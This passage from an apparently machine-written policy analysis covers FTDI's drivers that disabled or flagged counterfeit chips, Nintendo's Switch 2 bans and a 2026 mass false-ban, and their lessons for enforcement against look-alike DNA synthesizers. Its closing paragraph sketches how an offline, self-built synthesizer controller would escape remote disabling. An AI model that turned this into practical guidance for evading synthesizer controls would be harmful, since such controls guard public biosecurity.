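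But the counterfeiters had already been paid, and the people who lost equipment usually had no way of knowing what was inside it. In *Watch That Windows Update*, on a forum for router software, oxo (2014) described a cable that worked once and then stopped. He had thought "FTDI" was just part of the cable's description. Another Hackaday reader said a friend's vinyl cutter had stopped working. After a long search for the fault, the friend replaced the fake chip with a genuine one.

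Even professional resellers had to check whether their chips were genuine. SparkFun, which sells electronics to hobbyists, had about 30 products with the FT232. It could quickly rule out counterfeits in the boards it assembled itself, because it bought those chips from reputable suppliers, but it had to test the boards that arrived ready-made.

Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* quotes Sherwin Siy of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology law, who argued that FTDI's rights in its designs and brand did not entitle it to break other people's chips. He wrote that a French winemaker can't walk into an American shop and smash the bottles of "California Champagne", and that FTDI should have gone to court.

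Skilled owners could undo the damage. In *Watch That Windows Update*, Palsson (2014) pointed other programmers to a Linux workaround by October 23. FTDI's own configuration tool could restore the product number, and programmer Mark Lord released free tools that did the same, according to Hackaday. The penalty was therefore lightest for people who understood the chip, including anyone who had knowingly bought a fake, while someone who just owned a vinyl cutter might have thrown it away.

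### The 2016 driver

In early 2016 FTDI released another driver through Windows Update. This one inserted "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" into the data but did not change the chip's memory. Zeptobars had suggested something similar to FTDI two years earlier, so that owners would at least know why a device had failed.

A person reading the message on a screen would understand it, but a machine would treat it as data. If a controller expects a temperature and receives a line of text, well-written software rejects the text, but poorly written software may behave unpredictably. Hackaday (2016) warned of problems in industrial and medical equipment but gave no example of anyone getting hurt. A reader had earlier remarked that he was still waiting to hear of a death. Another reader said that FTDI, in its data sheet, told designers not to use the chip where a failure could injure someone. However, FTDI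 could not know where the counterfeits had ended up.

FTDI stopped tweeting and blocked some critics, according to Adafruit's *The latest FTDI drivers via Windows update cause issues with fake chips* (2016). Owners began to avoid FTDI's updates. Pruitt (2016) told a mailing list for radio users to stay with older drivers. Hackaday said the only ways to avoid the new driver were to use Linux or turn off Windows Update, though it didn't recommend the latter. Readers pointed out that owners could block only driver updates.

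Several engineers said they would no longer design products around FTDI's chips because they couldn't be sure of getting genuine ones. FTDI may have lost some sales of genuine chips through its campaign against fakes. But a reader who returned to the discussion a couple of years later thought the company had survived the backlash.

### Nintendo's bans

Nintendo has more control over its consoles than FTDI had over the counterfeit chips, because console owners need its servers for online play and downloads. Nintendo's user agreement lets the company disable modified consoles and install updates without notice. The agreement also warns that a console may permanently stop working after an update if the owner has modified it or uses an unauthorized accessory. In the reported cases, though, Nintendo has only cut consoles off from its online services.

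Switch 2 owners whom Nintendo banned in 2025 for using MIG Switch flash cartridges lost access to its online shop and game updates, and could no longer install games from Game-Key cards, which are cartridges that require a download. The ban applies to the console, so switching accounts doesn't help, according to 3DM's *大批Switch2遭禁后突然解封 任天堂致歉称服务器错误* (2026). Some banned consoles later appeared for sale secondhand (Nintendo Life (2025)), which passed the penalty on to their new owners.

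In June 2025 Procon-SP, the consumer protection agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo, called parts of the agreement "abusive" and asked Nintendo to change them. It objected to Nintendo cutting customers off, without a proper explanation, from services they had paid for, according to Wccftech's *Nintendo’s Ability To Brick Nintendo Switch 2 Consoles Is Being Challenged*. Nintendo had 20 days to respond (GosuGamers' *Nintendo is under fire in Brazil over 'bricking' practices*). More than a year later, news reports mentioned the challenge but no ruling.

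By then Nintendo had made a much bigger mistake. On September 5, 2026, Switch 2 owners in Asia, Europe and the United States began seeing a message that Nintendo had permanently banned their consoles for breaking its rules. Parreno reported in *Did Nintendo Ban Your Switch 2 This Weekend?* (2026) that many of them had never used a flash cartridge. One Japanese player said the ban came two days after he bought his console and new games from a well-known retailer. Support staff at first blamed illegal software, according to The News International's *Nintendo Switch 2 bans lifted after mass ‘false ban’ incident* (2026).

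They later blamed a server fault, and many owners had regained access by September 7, some just by restarting the console (GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans*). Nintendo had not yet commented publicly or said how many owners were affected, but one player counted at least 150 complaints on a single Chinese social network. If the fault had triggered an FTDI-style command that damaged each console's memory, Nintendo could not have fixed the problem from its servers in a weekend.

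Nintendo's lawsuits against sellers avoid this risk, because an error in court can hurt a dealer but can't disconnect thousands of innocent owners. In September 2026 the company won a Dutch case over the MIG Switch cards (GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands*). The court ruled that selling such devices is unlawful, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Wins Court Case Ruling The Sale Of Switch "Circumvention Devices" Unlawful* (2026).

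### Warning, refusing service and disabling

An authority that discovered look-alike synthesizers in use could warn their owners, have suppliers and online services refuse them, or send a command that disabled the machines:

| Response | If the machine is really certified | If it runs critical equipment | Who might owe compensation | Effect on trust in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The owner loses time checking | Little danger, if the warning stays out of the machine's data | The seller of the fake | Small |
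| Refuse service | Work stops until someone corrects the error | Manageable with notice and a backup | The seller, and the authority if it was wrong | Moderate, if an update delivers the refusal |
| Disable | The owner needs a repair or a new machine | It may fail in the middle of a task | The seller, and whoever sent the command | Severe |

Automatic checks make false positives more serious because they happen so often. Suppose that an authority checks 10,000 certified synthesizers online every week, and that each check has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly failing a good machine. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given machine fails at least once in a year is

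1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent, which is roughly 500 honest laboratories. If a failure led to a refusal, most of them might lose a day's work. If it triggered a disabling command, they would all need repairs.

Requiring a second failure before acting would prevent most of these errors, but not one like Nintendo's, where a server fault affects many machines at once. The authority could also limit how many machines its system may refuse in a day. If the number jumped, a person would have to investigate before more laboratories lost service.

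Drivers that refuse to work with counterfeits can also miss some of them. Prolific, a rival of FTDI, wrote drivers that reject counterfeits of its chips without altering them. A Hackaday reader who bought four fake Prolific chips found that the driver detected only one. Attestation should detect fakes more reliably than a test of a chip's behavior, provided the private keys are secure.

Any refusal should take effect between jobs. A synthesizer that stops halfway through a strand only wastes chemicals, but a patient monitor or a chemical plant's controller that stops without notice could injure someone. For equipment like that, the authority should warn the owner and allow time to install a replacement, unless leaving the look-alike running is more dangerous than stopping it immediately.

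Liability depends partly on what the owner agreed to. FTDI's license apparently warned that the driver might damage fakes, but a Hackaday reader pointed out that Windows Update doesn't display the license. A government could give its authority clearer legal power to disable fakes, and require it to hear appeals and compensate people who bought fakes in good faith. In the earlier example of 20 fake controllers in a country, giving each deceived laboratory a certified board worth $2,000 would cost $40,000. Free replacements would also encourage laboratories to report fakes. The authority would need to see a receipt naming the dealer, or people might buy cheap fakes to exchange for certified boards.

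If laboratories feared that an update might disable their machines, some would stop installing updates, leaving security flaws unfixed. The authority could reduce this fear by never putting enforcement commands in security updates, and by publishing each update's code so that outsiders could check.

Overall, a warning followed by refusal looks much better than disabling. Refusal stops most of what disabling would stop, and the authority can reverse a mistaken refusal.

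### Offline devices and willing owners

All three responses work best on owners who stay connected and want a legitimate device. FTDI's command reached only fakes that someone plugged into a Windows computer with the new driver. One Hackaday reader thought his Arduino contained a fake but wasn't worried, because he used it only with Linux.

Some buyers knew they were getting fakes. Another reader described $30 copies of a $350 cable for diagnosing car faults, and said both the copies and the original used FTDI-type chips. The owner of a $30 cable would learn nothing from a warning. If the latest driver didn't work with the cable, the owner could keep an old driver on a laptop that never went online.

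Console owners can also refuse updates. A Nintendo update in November 2026 closed a flaw that had let people run unapproved software on the Switch 2, according to Universo Nintendo's *Nintendo Switch 2 tem brecha de jailbreak corrigida na atualização 23.5.0*. An owner who wants to keep the flaw can leave the console offline and not install the update, but gives up Nintendo's online services, which may require current software.

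A disabling command also works only on a device that receives and executes it. The fake FT232s accepted FTDI's command because their makers had designed them to work with FTDI's driver, and the counterfeit Cisco switches failed only after their owner installed Cisco's update. Someone who builds a synthesizer controller from an ordinary microcontroller can write all its software and leave out the network connection, so no command would reach it. The builder would still have to buy reagents, but could stock up before the authority learned of the machine.
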